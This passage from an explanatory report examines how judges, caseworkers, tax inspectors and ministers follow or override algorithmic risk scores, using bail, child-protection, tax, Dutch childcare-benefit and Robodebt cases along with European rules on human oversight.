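Making people accountable has also had disappointing results. When Mosier and colleagues told pilots that they would be accountable for their performance, it made no significant difference. Pilots who reported feeling accountable did check the automation more and make fewer errors, but careful pilots may be more likely to feel accountable in the first place. A law that makes an official responsible for overseeing a machine may therefore not make her check its output.

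Explaining how an algorithm works can reduce aversion to it. Sunstein and Gaffe cite an algorithm that was better than people's friends at predicting which jokes they would find funny. People were more willing to use it once they had a better idea of how it worked. But Sunstein and Gaffe warn that people who feel they understand an algorithm may be more likely to second-guess and overrule it. Explanations can also increase automation bias. According to a 2025 review by Romeo and Conti, which Kahn and colleagues cite, explanations that are too simple or too demanding can encourage misplaced trust, especially among people who know little about AI.

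Romeo and Conti found that the most effective designs encourage people to engage critically with the output and verify it independently. The benefits caseworker, for example, could have to open the original payslips before she can act on the software's recommendation. These checks take time, and agencies often buy such software to save time.

A remedy for either automation bias or algorithm aversion can worsen the other. Letting officials modify a forecast may persuade them to use a good program, but it doesn't make them check a bad one. A campaign to raise trust in machines could reduce aversion but leave more errors undetected. Telling people how well a system performed in testing is more promising, because it gives them a reason to rely more on good systems and less on bad ones. The cadets seemed to use such information, while the public largely ignored it.

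### Automation bias and advice that people dislike

Automation bias does not refute the prediction that decision-makers will never defer to a machine whose output they dislike. Students and pilots followed machines even when the machines were wrong, but the students had no reason to care whether the correct button was red or blue, and the participants in the aircraft study had no reason to want a particular plane to be friendly. People who follow advice when they are indifferent to the answer may still reject advice they dislike.

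The prediction applies even less to errors of omission. When a caseworker misses a fraudulent claim because the software did not flag it, she has received no output to dislike.

The false fire warning is a better test, because no pilot wants an engine fire. Almost all the pilots accepted the warning and acted on it. But the system was designed to keep the flight safe, which the pilots also wanted, and ignoring a real fire could have killed everyone on board. A minister whose program recommends closing the hospital in her constituency may not want what the program was designed to achieve, and keeping the hospital open could help her win the next election.

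Some evidence on algorithm aversion supports a weaker version of the prediction. Sunstein and Gaffe report that people are less likely to rely on an algorithm when it forecasts losses than when it forecasts gains. In their example, a bond trader follows the algorithm when it projects profits, but turns to his own judgment or a more optimistic colleague when it projects a loss. They point out that this penalises algorithms for pessimism rather than inaccuracy.

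They also cite a study of ride-sharing drivers, who were less likely to follow an algorithm's directions that conflicted with their experience. The drivers may have had good reason, because the algorithm was designed to make the best use of all the drivers together, and some could have earned more by ignoring it. Like the minister, they could reject the advice because it served a different goal from their own.

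A direct test of the prediction would have to vary both whether the advice was right and whether the decision-maker wanted to hear it. It might show that automation bias and dislike of the advice reinforce each other. A minister who accepts welcome forecasts unchecked and scrutinises only unwelcome ones would find many of the program's pessimistic errors but almost none of its optimistic ones.

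## What judges and caseworkers do with machine recommendations

Judges and caseworkers use risk scores in decisions that can put someone in jail or leave a child with a violent parent, so mistakes do far more harm than they would in a laboratory. In most of the offices that researchers have studied, officials followed some of the software's recommendations and overrode others. The results depended heavily on whether the officials had useful information that the software lacked.

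### Bail in Kentucky and sentencing in Virginia

A 2011 law in Kentucky requires judges to consider a risk score when they set bail. Supporters hoped this would keep more low-risk defendants out of jail. The law helped at first, but The Intercept (2020) reports that more than half of the benefit had disappeared by the start of 2016. Ashley Spalding, of the Kentucky Center for Economic Policy, told the outlet that judges often disregarded the tool. Nobody oversaw how judges used the scores, and they faced no penalty for ignoring them.

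Megan Stevenson, a law professor who has studied Kentucky's tool, told The Intercept that judges tended to read a moderate score as low risk if the defendant was white and as a warning if he was Black. This looks like selective adherence in real decisions, though race was probably not the only difference between these defendants. Geography also contributed to the racial gap in jailing. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) cites a finding that judges in whiter counties followed the tool more often.

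Statewide averages can hide large differences between judges. According to a brief from the American Constitution Society (2018), some judges follow the recommendations most of the time and others only rarely.

Virginia gives judges a risk score when they sentence people for felonies. The state explicitly told judges that the tool was meant to reduce the prison population (Stevenson 2021, lecture abstract). *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac 2024) found that the scores changed sentences but brought no detectable gain in public safety or fall in incarceration. A 2019 version of the paper reported that people with high scores received longer sentences and people with low scores shorter ones, and that judges seemed to use the scores less over time.

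The judges departed from the recommendations in systematic ways, which Stevenson and Doleac take as a sign that they had other aims. The law lets a sentencing judge consider blame and punishment as well as risk. For example, being young usually raises a person's predicted risk of reoffending, but a judge may see it as a reason for mercy. That judge could accept that the score is accurate and still give a young offender a lighter sentence than recommended.

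### Inferring what a detained defendant would have done

Bail is a simpler test of judges' accuracy, because in many places judges must by law consider only whether a defendant will miss court or commit another crime. But nobody learns how a detained defendant would have behaved if released. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem, because the judge's decisions determine which outcomes are recorded.

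Researchers can't accurately evaluate the algorithm by looking only at the low-scoring defendants whom judges released. If judges have any skill, the low-scoring defendants they detained were more dangerous, and leaving them out makes the algorithm look better than it is.

In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2025) studied bail decisions in a large mid-Atlantic city, where cases reach judges more or less at random. Strict and lenient judges therefore see similar defendants, so the behavior of defendants released by lenient judges shows how some of those detained by strict judges would probably have behaved.

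Suppose a judge releases 80 of every 100 defendants, and 14% of those she releases miss a hearing or face a new arrest. An algorithm with the same release rate would release the 80 with the lowest scores. Judges who release 80% of this low-scoring group see misconduct from 10% of the people they release, and judges who release 90% of it see 11%. If the trend continues, releasing the whole group would lead to misconduct by 12%. The researchers can then calculate the effect of the judge's discretion:

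effect of discretion = judge's misconduct rate − algorithm's misconduct rate at the same release rate

In this example, the difference is 14% − 12%, or two percentage points more misconduct. Using the same release rate for the judge and the algorithm matters because a judge may override the algorithm simply because she is more lenient. She would then see more misconduct even if she were as good as the algorithm at telling which defendants were dangerous.

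The method depends on the trend continuing to the point where judges release everyone in the group. Angelova and colleagues tried several ways of extending the trend and got similar results. They also calculated a range without using the random assignment of judges, assuming first that every detained defendant would have behaved well and then that every one would have offended. The share of judges who did worse than the algorithm then ranged from 0% to 98%.

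### What bail judges' overrides achieved

The city's judges received a report with a recommendation and two risk scores from 1 to 6, one for missing court and one for new crimes. They often overrode the recommendation, for both low-risk and high-risk defendants. In their 2023 working paper, Angelova and colleagues estimate that the judges' discretion raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points (15%) compared with letting the algorithm choose the same number of people to release.

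About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it. Nearly 70% would have done better by picking at random which recommendations to override. But the other 10% of judges did better than the algorithm, so forbidding overrides would have made their decisions worse.

The better judges overrode recommendations about as often as the others, and in broadly similar kinds of cases, so a court could not have identified them from override rates alone. They were also similar in age, politics and experience, but were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement.

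The better and weaker judges seem to have differed mainly in how they used information that the algorithm did not have. The weaker judges gave too much weight to facts such as an out-of-state address. They also detained more low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which another defendant had been arrested for a serious violent crime while on pretrial release. In a survey, the better judges put more importance on mental health, drug problems and money, while the weaker ones put more on demographic factors such as race.

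A judge might override a recommendation for reasons this measure misses. She may, for instance, care more about violent crime than missed hearings and be good at predicting violence. The researchers tested this by counting different types of misconduct separately and by weighting them by their cost to society, and the results were similar.

Public scrutiny made judges follow the algorithm more without making their decisions more accurate. In *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024) found that judges facing re-election were much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote. They returned to their usual behavior soon afterwards, and misconduct by defendants hardly changed. The judges may have wanted to avoid blame if a defendant they released committed a crime during the campaign.

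### A randomised trial in Dane County

In Dane County, Wisconsin, researchers randomly chose the bail hearings in which a judge would see a score called the Public Safety Assessment. It uses the defendant's age and criminal history to recommend either cash bail or a signature bond, which lets the defendant go without a deposit. Imai and Jiang (2020), in *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*, analysed preliminary data from the trial. The table is based on later figures from Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*

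| | Judge did not see the score | Judge saw the score |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | 943 | 948 |
| Decisions that differed from the recommendation | 30.1% | 24.5% |
| Tool recommended cash bail, judge chose a signature bond | 195 of 344 (57%) | 162 of 335 (48%) |
| Tool recommended a signature bond, judge chose cash bail | 89 of 599 (15%) | 70 of 613 (11%) |

The researchers had the tool's recommendation for every case, including those in which the judge didn't see it. The left column can therefore show how often the judge disagreed with the tool without seeing its recommendation, which ordinary court records can't show. About 70% of the decisions would have matched the tool's recommendation even if the judge had never seen a score. Seeing the score reduced disagreement by 5.6 percentage points, or a little under a fifth.

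The judge overrode recommendations for cash bail about four times as often as recommendations for a signature bond. But most of this difference also appeared when the judge had not seen the score, so it arose mainly because the judge was more lenient than the tool, not because the judge was reacting against it.

Randomisation also lets researchers compare errors without knowing what the people who received cash bail would have done on a signature bond. Suppose there are two groups of 100 defendants, and the judge sees scores only for the second group. Because defendants are assigned at random, each group should contain about the same number, N, of people who would behave well if released, although nobody knows what N is.

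In the first group the judge releases 75 people, of whom 60 behave well and 15 do not. The judge wrongly requires cash bail from N − 60 people and wrongly releases 15, for a total of N − 45 errors. In the second group the judge also releases 75, of whom 62 behave well and 13 do not, for a total of N − 49 errors. The score prevents four errors, whatever N is. This comparison is valid only if the score affects defendants solely through the judge's decision, so the judge must not, for example, warn a defendant about his score.

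In the real trial, the score made no significant difference to the judge's error rate. Ben-Michael and colleagues estimate that always following the tool would have produced more errors than the judge made, mostly because it would have required cash bail from people who would have behaved well without it. Replacing the judge with a large language model would also have made decisions less accurate.

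This result does not necessarily contradict the finding that most judges in the mid-Atlantic city did worse than an algorithm, because the studies made different comparisons. The Dane County tool recommended cash bail in about 36% of cases, while the judge required it in about 25%, and the researchers counted the tool's extra strictness against it. Angelova and her colleagues removed differences in strictness by comparing each judge with an algorithm at the same release rate. A tool can rank defendants well and still recommend cash bail for too many of them. The trial also involved only one judge, who may have been unusually good.

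### Faulty scores in Allegheny County

Child-protection agencies in the United States receive far more reports of abuse and neglect than they can investigate. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, hotline workers have used a risk score from 1 to 20 since August 2016 to help decide which families to investigate. The software labels the riskiest families "mandatory", but a worker can still decide not to investigate with a supervisor's approval.

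The county later found that a technical fault had put wrong data into the software, making some scores too high or too low. De-Arteaga and colleagues used this fault to study how workers respond to bad advice, which nobody could ethically give them on purpose. Their data covered 11,802 reports from before and after the county introduced the score.

Workers investigated about 45% of reports both before and after the software was introduced, but they changed which ones. They investigated 71% of the families whom a correct score would have labelled mandatory, up from 58%. They still did not investigate 34% of the families whom the software labelled mandatory, or 43% of those it labelled mandatory by mistake.

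The workers were better at catching scores that were too low. Among families with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they sent investigators to almost 60% of those whose true score was higher than the one displayed, and to around 30% of the others. Investigators then offered services to more than half of the families they visited whose scores were too low, compared with 15% of the others, which suggests that the workers had good reason to send them.

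This doesn't show that workers noticed the faults, because they also had the caller's account and the county's records, which often gave the right information even when the score was wrong. A worker who relied on these and paid little attention to the score would still have made decisions closer to the correct score than to the faulty one.

The rise in investigations of high-risk families after the tool arrived is harder to explain, because the displayed scores can't easily account for all of it. Among families whose correct score was high enough for the mandatory label, workers investigated about the same share even when the displayed score was much too low. Workers may have learned from the scores which details in a family's history to look for, or something else may have changed at the same time, although the researchers found no change in policy or in the type of calls.

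### Randomised trials in child protection

The same group of designers built a similar tool for a large county in Colorado. Grimon and Mills (2025), in *Better Together?*, randomly assigned 4,681 children to have their scores available or hidden. Teams of about six social workers met each morning to discuss new reports. Looking up an available score was optional, and managers did not check whether the teams did so. The teams recorded the scores in at least 73% of cases.

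The tool scored children on how likely they were to enter foster care within two years. Children whose scores were available to the teams went on to have about 0.15 hospital visits for injuries each, compared with 0.21 for the others, or 29% fewer. When teams could see the scores, they investigated the same share of children overall and did not investigate high-scoring children any more often, so the tool seemed to have no effect by the usual measures of reliance.

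The fall is statistically significant, but the standard error implies that the real reduction could be anywhere from about 6% to about 50%. The hospital results also come only from children who entered during the trial's first year. The researchers had not planned this restriction in advance, but they found similar results for all the children.

Hospital records cover children whether or not anyone investigated their families, so Grimon and Mills could see what happened to children whom teams had decided not to investigate. Those children suffered less harm afterwards if the team had access to the score, so the teams had become better at recognising who was safe. Investigators sent by teams with the score were also more likely to find an injury.

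The teams' notes suggest an explanation. The score summarised the family's history with the agency but did not account for the new allegation, so teams paid more attention to what the caller had reported, to all the children in the household, and to which adult had custody. They used the score to decide where to look, which is closer to treating it as an input than to deferring to it.

The trial also suggests that requiring teams to investigate every high-scoring child would not have helped, because the teams were good at identifying high-scoring children who were in little danger. In the August 2025 version, Grimon and Mills conclude that workers with the tool did better than the tool would have done alone, but in their January version they describe the estimates behind this comparison as imprecise.

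In a newer trial, supervisors responded more directly to the score. *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* (Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo, 2026) studied 4,752 reports over 14 months in Northampton County. When supervisors saw the score, children with the highest predicted risk received more services and foster placements, while little changed for the rest. There were also fewer later reports of maltreatment. Two trials of similar tools have now found benefits for children, although high-scoring children got more intervention only in Northampton.

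### Tax inspectors in Senegal

In Senegal, researchers let inspectors choose half of the year's tax audits and had a risk-scoring algorithm choose the other half. In *Algorithms and Bureaucrats*, Bachas, Brockmeyer and colleagues report that inspectors were 17 percentage points less likely to carry out an audit if the algorithm had chosen it. The algorithm's audits also detected 47% less evasion and were less cost-effective.

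The estimate for evasion has changed a lot between versions. An earlier version by Bachas and colleagues put the gap at 89%. *How to target enforcement at scale?* (Bachas, Brockmeyer and colleagues, 2021) had found equal evasion rates for the two kinds of audit, and inspectors had collected more in fines because they chose larger firms. The finding that inspectors left more of the algorithm's audits undone barely changed between the later versions, with a gap of 17 or 18 points.

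Inspectors can override a recommendation without openly rejecting it by leaving the audit undone. Brockmeyer reports in an earlier abstract that observable differences between the firms don't explain why inspectors carried out fewer of the algorithm's audits. The inspectors may have known that some of these firms had little to hide, or they may have preferred the cases they had chosen themselves. Bachas and colleagues add in one version that using the algorithm did not reduce corruption, which had been a possible reason to prefer it.

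Officials in Senegal did worse than an algorithm at valuing property for tax. Knebelmann and Sarr (2023) report in an abstract that they randomly assigned neighbourhoods to valuation methods that gave officials different amounts of discretion, then compared the results with market values from licensed assessors. In *Discretion versus algorithms*, Knebelmann, Pouliquen and Sarr (2026) conclude that the officials did worse because their knowledge was limited, not because they colluded with owners. Taxpayers who owed the same amount did not mind whether an algorithm had made the decision.

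### Why one office follows a tool and another ignores it

The child-protection studies are the easiest to compare because the offices had similar tasks and tools.

| | Allegheny County | Colorado county | Northampton County |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who used the score | Hotline workers | Teams of about six | Supervisors |
| Freedom to depart from it | Approval needed for the highest scores | Complete, and looking was optional | Supervisors kept their discretion |
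| Change for high-scoring children | More investigations | No more investigations | More services and foster placements |

Effort probably explains part of the difference between Allegheny and Colorado. A worker in Allegheny had to persuade a supervisor before dismissing a family with the mandatory label, while a team in Colorado could simply move on to the next report. Even so, workers in Allegheny dismissed a third of these families.

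The wording of a recommendation can also affect decisions, even when judges are free to reject it. In the mid-Atlantic city, release rates dropped sharply at the score where the recommendation changed from release to detention, although defendants just above and below that score had nearly the same risk. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright found that lenient recommendations raised lenient bail decisions by 30% to 40% in marginal cases.

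Supervision seems to matter less for getting people to look at a tool than for getting them to follow it. Colorado's managers encouraged teams to look up the score but did not monitor them, and the teams usually looked it up anyway. Kentucky's judges had no oversight either, and many went back to their old habits. One difference is that the Colorado workers had helped design their tool and knew what it left out, so they had more reason to find it useful.

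Training can also teach people when a tool should not decide a case. Before the Colorado trial, workers practised on example cases. In one, a child had no history with the agency but there was a clear allegation of sexual abuse, and workers had to investigate whatever the score. Hotline workers in Allegheny received much less explanation. *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (2023) cites a study in which they considered the tool unreliable because it behaved unexpectedly, and made a game together of figuring out how it worked.

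The Allegheny workers had also learned to assess families before the score existed. De-Arteaga and colleagues think this may have helped them make good decisions when the scores were wrong, and ask whether people hired later would do as well. If not, an office could become more dependent on a tool as new workers replace experienced ones, even if its rules stay the same.

Information the machine lacks helps only people who can use it well. The caller's allegation was clearly relevant to a child's safety, and hotline workers were used to judging such calls. Most of the bail judges also had extra information about defendants, but they made worse predictions when they relied on it. The tax inspectors probably knew useful things about local firms, while the property officials knew too little about house prices for their discretion to help much.

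Heavy workloads can make people accept advice that they would otherwise question. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite studies in which time pressure and complicated tasks increased over-reliance. This may have happened in Polish job centres, where a computer sorted unemployed people into profiles that determined what help they could get. Clerks could change the profile but rarely did. They may have deferred to the computer, agreed with most of the profiles, or had no time to form a view of their own.

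Thea Snow interviewed public officials about their use of algorithmic tools and found that most combined the tool with their own judgment and that deferring to it was rare. This fits the court and child-protection studies, though interviews are weaker evidence because a clerk who accepts nearly every profile after a quick look at the file could sincerely say that she uses her own judgment.

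## Responsibility, blame and the requirement of human oversight

An official who follows a recommendation can blame it if the decision turns out badly, but one who wrongly overrides it has nobody else to blame. This can push officials to follow advice they dislike or deter them from asking for it at all.

### The cost of an override

Suppose a council leader must decide whether to close an old bridge for repairs just before an election. Closing it would anger drivers, and she rates the harm to herself at 10. She thinks the bridge has a 5% chance of partly collapsing if it stays open. If it collapses and she had no advice, the harm from blame will be 100. If a program had advised her to close it, the harm will be 300, because people will ask why she ignored the warning. If the program had advised her to keep it open, the harm will be only 40, because she can share the blame with the people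 who built the program.

| | Expected cost of keeping the bridge open | Cost of closing it |
|---|---|---|
| No advice | 5% × 100 = 5 | 10 |
| Program advised closing it | 5% × 300 = 15 | 10 |
| Program advised keeping it open | 5% × 40 = 2 | 10 |

Without advice, she keeps the bridge open. If the program advises closing it, she closes it, although she still dislikes the closure and still puts the chance of a collapse at 5%. A good program should also change her estimate, but the example leaves this out to show the effect of blame alone. If closing the bridge would cost her 20, she would override the program despite the blame she would risk, because the expected cost of overriding it is only 15.

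Now suppose she can choose whether to consult the program, and its advice will go on record. If q is the chance that it will advise closure, the expected cost of consulting it is:

10q + 2(1 − q) = 2 + 8q

She loses 5 if she doesn't consult the machine, so she will consult it only if q is below 37.5%. She asks for advice when she expects to like it, much like the managers who turned down Hanson's prediction markets.

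Not asking the program no longer protects her if voters expect every council to use it. Suppose a collapse would then bring her a loss of 200 if she had never asked. Keeping the bridge open without advice now has an expected loss of 10, and consulting the program has a lower expected loss unless she is certain that it will advise closure.

The example assumes that following advice reduces blame, but Ozer and colleagues' study of judges found no such reduction. If voters treat the council leader the same way, she loses 100 if the bridge collapses, even if the program advised her to keep it open. Consulting the program then leaves her 5 + 5q worse off.

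### Albright's study of bail in Kentucky

McKay (2025) points out in *Who decides?* that a bail judge's mistake is visible only if it was lenient. A machine's recommendation to release someone therefore helps protect the judge from blame for making the riskier choice.

Albright separated this effect from the effect of the information in a risk score. Before June 2011, Kentucky's judges decided bail over the phone, and the court employee who called them could tell them whether the defendant was low, moderate or high risk. A new law then recommended release without money bail for low-risk and moderate-risk defendants. It did not change how the state calculated risk. Judges could override the recommendation with a few words, such as "flight risk".

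Albright studied about 131,000 cases from March 2011 to June 2013 to see how a recommendation affected judges who already knew each defendant's risk level. The share of low-risk and moderate-risk defendants released without money bail rose by about 15 percentage points, from 31%. There was no similar rise for high-risk defendants, who got no recommendation. This suggests that recommendations do more than inform judges about risk.

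The most precise test compares defendants near the cut-off. A score of 13 counted as moderate risk and 14 as high risk, so two very similar defendants could get different treatment. Even before the law, defendants just below the cut-off were 6.5 percentage points more likely to avoid money bail, partly because the judge heard "moderate" instead of "high". After the law, the gap was 12.7 points. The 6.2-point increase is an estimate of the recommendation's added effect.

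This estimate may be slightly too high, because the law also required judges to consider the risk level, which had been optional. To find out how often they had already done so, Albright looked at the cut-off between low and moderate risk, where the label changed but the recommendation did not. The gap there was 7.9 points before the law and 9.9 points after it, which suggests that judges had already used the risk level in about 80% of cases. After adjusting for the other 20%, the estimated effect of the recommendation is between 4.6 and 6.2 points. Of defendants with a score of 14, 16% avoided money bail, so this is an increase of roughly 30% to 40%.

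Albright also looked at people accused of minor offences who had no risk factors. Any judge could tell they were low risk, yet the share who avoided money bail rose by about 15 percentage points, from 66%.

Albright thinks judges became more lenient because some of the blame for a bad release would now go to the legislature. The data are consistent with this but don't measure blame. Judges may instead have felt they should respect the legislature's wishes, or found it easier to agree than to give a reason for disagreeing. The Intercept's report that more than half of the law's benefit had disappeared by 2016 also counts against the blame explanation, since the law still gave judges the same protection from blame.

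*Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences* (McLaughlin and Spiess, 2022) models how a recommendation could change what people want to do as well as what they believe. The model predicts a stronger effect on people with less experience or less information about the case. If the model is right, a new caseworker will be more afraid than an experienced one to go against the software's recommendation.

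### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

From 2013, the Dutch tax authority used a model that gave applications for childcare benefit a risk score and sent the highest-scoring ones to staff for a manual check. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) reports that the model treated foreign nationality as a risk factor and that staff were given no reason for a high score. They could read the family's file but could not tell whether the model had picked it for a suspicious payment or for foreign nationality.

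Much of the harm came from rules unrelated to the model. When parents made a small mistake, such as failing to pay part of their share of the costs, the authority often demanded back the whole year's benefit. Some families owed tens of thousands of euros. The Council of State, the highest court for these cases, upheld this strict reading of the law until October 2019.

Investigators also suspected whole groups of parents at once. In 2014 they stopped payments to about 300 families because they suspected the agency that arranged their childminders. In 2017 Sandra Palmen, a lawyer at the tax authority, advised that it had treated these parents wrongly and should compensate them. Her superiors did not act on her advice, a reminder that leaders can ignore unwelcome advice from a person as easily as from a machine.

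In December 2020, a parliamentary committee's report, *Unprecedented Injustice*, found that the state had violated basic principles of the rule of law, and it criticised ministers, the tax authority, the courts and parliament itself. The government resigned the next month, but the prime minister, Mark Rutte, won the election in March and stayed in office. The Dutch data protection authority found the tax authority's use of nationality unlawful and discriminatory, and in 2021 fined it €2.75 million. Prosecutors decided not to open a criminal investigation into the tax authority.

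### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme, announced in the 2015 budget, looked for people who had been overpaid benefits. It compared the income that recipients reported each fortnight with their yearly income in tax records. If the figures did not match and the person did not explain why, the system spread the yearly income evenly over the 26 fortnights. According to extracts from the official inquiry that Self-Employed Australia reposted, the government treated any resulting overpayment as a debt. It could take the money from the person's current benefits or tax refund, or send debt collectors.

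Averaging gives the wrong answer for anyone whose income changes during the year. Suppose a woman earns $1,000 a fortnight for six months, loses her job, and claims benefits for the next six months. Her average over the year is $500 a fortnight. She correctly reports no income while on benefits, but the calculation shows $500 of undeclared income in each of those fortnights.

The department had sometimes averaged incomes before, but staff had checked the cases. Information Age's *Crude and cruel shameful Robodebt findings laid bare* reports that removing the staff let the department start as many cases in a week as it used to in a year. AIhub's *The flawed algorithm at the heart of Robodebt* (2023) explains that during the scheme's online phase, nobody meaningfully reviewed the debts before the letters went out, and recipients had to prove they did not owe the money.

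Some staff objected. In January 2017 Kathryn Campbell, who ran the department, told employees by email that it had not changed how it assessed income or calculated debts. The Canberra Times reports that a front-line worker, Ms Taylor, replied that Campbell was being misled. The department resumed averaging in August 2017. The New Daily (2024) reports that a later inquiry found Campbell had caused it to do so when she knew, or ought to have known, that the debts might be wrong.

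Officials also had legal warnings. According to Lawyers Weekly's *Compromised in-house lawyers condemned in robodebt report*, another department, responsible for social security policy, received outside legal advice in 2018 and did not pass it on. In September 2019 the Solicitor-General advised that the government had no proper legal basis for debts that relied on averaging alone. The government stopped raising such debts that November. By then it had recovered over $750 million from almost 400,000 people, according to Canberra Daily's *Revealed*, which also reports that the scheme was linked to a number of suicides.

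The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) blamed both ministers and public servants. The Goulburn Post reports that the commission accused one minister, Alan Tudge, of using the media to discourage criticism, and said another, Christian Porter, should have asked to see any legal advice on the scheme. The public service commissioner later found 12 breaches of the code of conduct by Campbell and 13 by her successor, Renée Leon. SBS reports that ten other public servants, all unnamed, had also broken the code.

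The Royal Commission also referred six people to Australia's National Anti-Corruption Commission (NACC). In March 2026, NACC (2026) found serious corrupt conduct by two of them. It concluded that Mark Withnell had intentionally misled officials who were preparing the proposal for Cabinet in 2015, and that Serena Wilson had intentionally misled the Ombudsman in 2017. NACC's *Operation Myrtleford executive summary* explains that it did not refer either of them to prosecutors because there was not enough evidence that a criminal court could admit.

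It cleared the other four, including Scott Morrison, who was social services minister when the proposal went to Cabinet and later became prime minister. The Royal Commission had found that he allowed Cabinet to be misled. In *Statement regarding NACC rejection of Robodebt Royal Commission findings regarding Morrison conduct*, Morrison (2026) says the new findings clear him of this.

### Deference by staff and choices by leaders

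Neither scandal is good evidence of deference to machines, though people often cite both as examples of blind trust. In the online phase of Robodebt, letters went out without staff involvement, so staff had no recommendation to accept or reject. Staff who saw the results and complained trusted their own judgment over the system's output. In the Netherlands, staff may have deferred to high scores that they could not question, but they did not choose the repayment rules.

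The leaders had reasons to like what the systems produced. Robodebt promised large savings, and RealKM's *Robodebt royal commission findings revealed, individuals referred for criminal prosecution* reports that the Royal Commission wrote of public servants who wanted to oblige ministers "on a quest for savings". Dutch politicians wanted to look tough on benefit fraud. A minister who accepts a welcome output and dismisses the people who question it is not deferring to the machine.

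Blame also came too late to restrain them, because the NACC published its findings more than ten years after the 2015 proposal. In terms of the bridge example, a penalty of 300 has little effect on someone who expects to leave office before anyone imposes it.

The two cases give mixed evidence on whether human checks prevent harm. According to IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk*, the Royal Commission considered removing people from the process a key factor in the harm. The Dutch tax authority had people checking the files, but they did not prevent the scandal.

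### What European law requires

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly serious effects on them. The right doesn't apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, the person has explicitly consented to it, or a law authorises it with suitable safeguards. An agency can't avoid the rule by having an employee approve every output without looking. Under guidance from Europe's data protection authorities, the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision.

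In December 2023 the EU Court of Justice extended the rule to some credit scores. A lender had refused someone a loan after receiving a score from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA argued that it had only produced a number and the lender had made the decision. The court ruled that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. If only the lender's refusal counted as the decision, the applicant would have to get an explanation from the lender, which might not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

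The same reasoning could apply to a fraud score that a benefits office buys from a company, even if a caseworker signs every letter. A court would then have to decide how strongly the caseworkers rely on the score. This would be difficult for the court, as it is for researchers, because a high rate of agreement between caseworkers and the score is weak evidence of reliance.

The EU's AI Act adds duties for "high-risk" systems, which include many that governments use in welfare, policing and courts. Under Article 14, developers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, which the article mentions by name. Article 26 requires organisations using these systems to assign oversight to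 people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

These duties were due to apply to most high-risk systems from August 2026, but an amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed them, The National Law Review reported that month.

| Rule | Applies from |
|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | 25 May 2018 |
| AI Act, Article 14, for uses such as welfare, policing and courts | 2 December 2027 |
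| AI Act, Article 14, for AI in regulated products such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |

Some older systems may be exempt for longer, because the original Act gave public authorities until August 2030 to make high-risk systems they already used comply with it.

Being aware of automation bias does little to prevent it, as the warned students in the flight simulator showed. Article 14 also does not address the opposite error of rejecting good advice, which many of the bail judges in the mid-Atlantic city made.

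### Green's criticism

*The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2022) surveys 41 policy documents from around the world: 23 laws or proposed laws, 8 pieces of official guidance, and 10 documents on two controversial kinds of risk assessment. Some restrict solely automated decisions, as the GDPR does. Others stress that officials are free to depart from the algorithm, or require human involvement to be "meaningful", as a Washington State law on facial recognition does.

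Green argues that most research shows people can't reliably do what human oversight policies expect of them. The policies make matters worse, because they let governments adopt faulty algorithms on the assumption that somebody will catch the errors. They also let agencies and vendors blame the human overseer for errors that get through.

Albright gives the example of a company that used this defence after researchers found that its healthcare algorithm was racially biased. The company replied that the algorithm's recommendation was "just one of many data elements" that doctors would consider. The Kentucky results suggest that a recommendation can strongly affect decisions even when people have plenty of other information.

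Green proposes moving the main check on government algorithms from the individual official to the institution. He does not want to ban these algorithms or let them decide alone. An agency would have to explain in writing why an algorithm is suitable for the decision at all, and give evidence that any human oversight it plans will work. It could not use an algorithm that violates fundamental rights or is untrustworthy, even with a human overseer. The agency would then have to publish its case, and could start using the algorithm only after public review and democratic approval.

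One reply is that Green is too pessimistic about oversight, since child-protection workers in Allegheny County and Colorado seem to have made up for some of their tools' weaknesses. Green could accept these results, because his proposal allows human oversight where there is evidence that it works. But an agency can often get such evidence only by trying the tool on real cases, so his proposal would need an exception for trials.

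Human overseers may also be worth having even if they catch few errors. In *Humans in the Loop* (2023), the law professors Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price list other jobs a person can do, such as giving reasons for a decision, treating the people it affects with dignity, or slowing the process down. A claimant who loses her benefit may want someone to hear her side, whatever the error rate. That is a good reason to keep a person involved, though it does little to justify trusting a faulty algorithm.

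The proposal also depends on agencies telling the truth and on the public knowing what to look for. Officials justifying Robodebt in writing would have had to state its legal basis, which might have stopped the scheme. But if officials were willing to mislead colleagues preparing a Cabinet submission, they could have misled the public too. Public approval can also be a poor test, as it was in Ofqual's consultation on its grading algorithm.

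Another objection is that the test applies only to the algorithm. If an agency fails it, officials go on deciding as before, and nobody has to show that their unaided judgment is any good. Meehl's comparisons suggest that it often isn't. A fairer test would require evidence about both the algorithm and the officials' judgment.

Public approval could also make officials more likely to follow the tool. If Albright is right about blame, Kentucky's judges became more lenient because the legislature had endorsed the recommendation. Caseworkers would find it harder to override scores they doubt if the public had reviewed the software and elected representatives had approved it.

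## Officials who question, choose and change their AI advisers

An official can follow a risk score or override it, but she can't ask it for reasons, and the score will be the same if she checks it again tomorrow. A conversational assistant can explain its answer and answer the same question again in different words. If she still dislikes the answer, she can try a competing company's assistant. An official with enough power can also order staff to alter the system.

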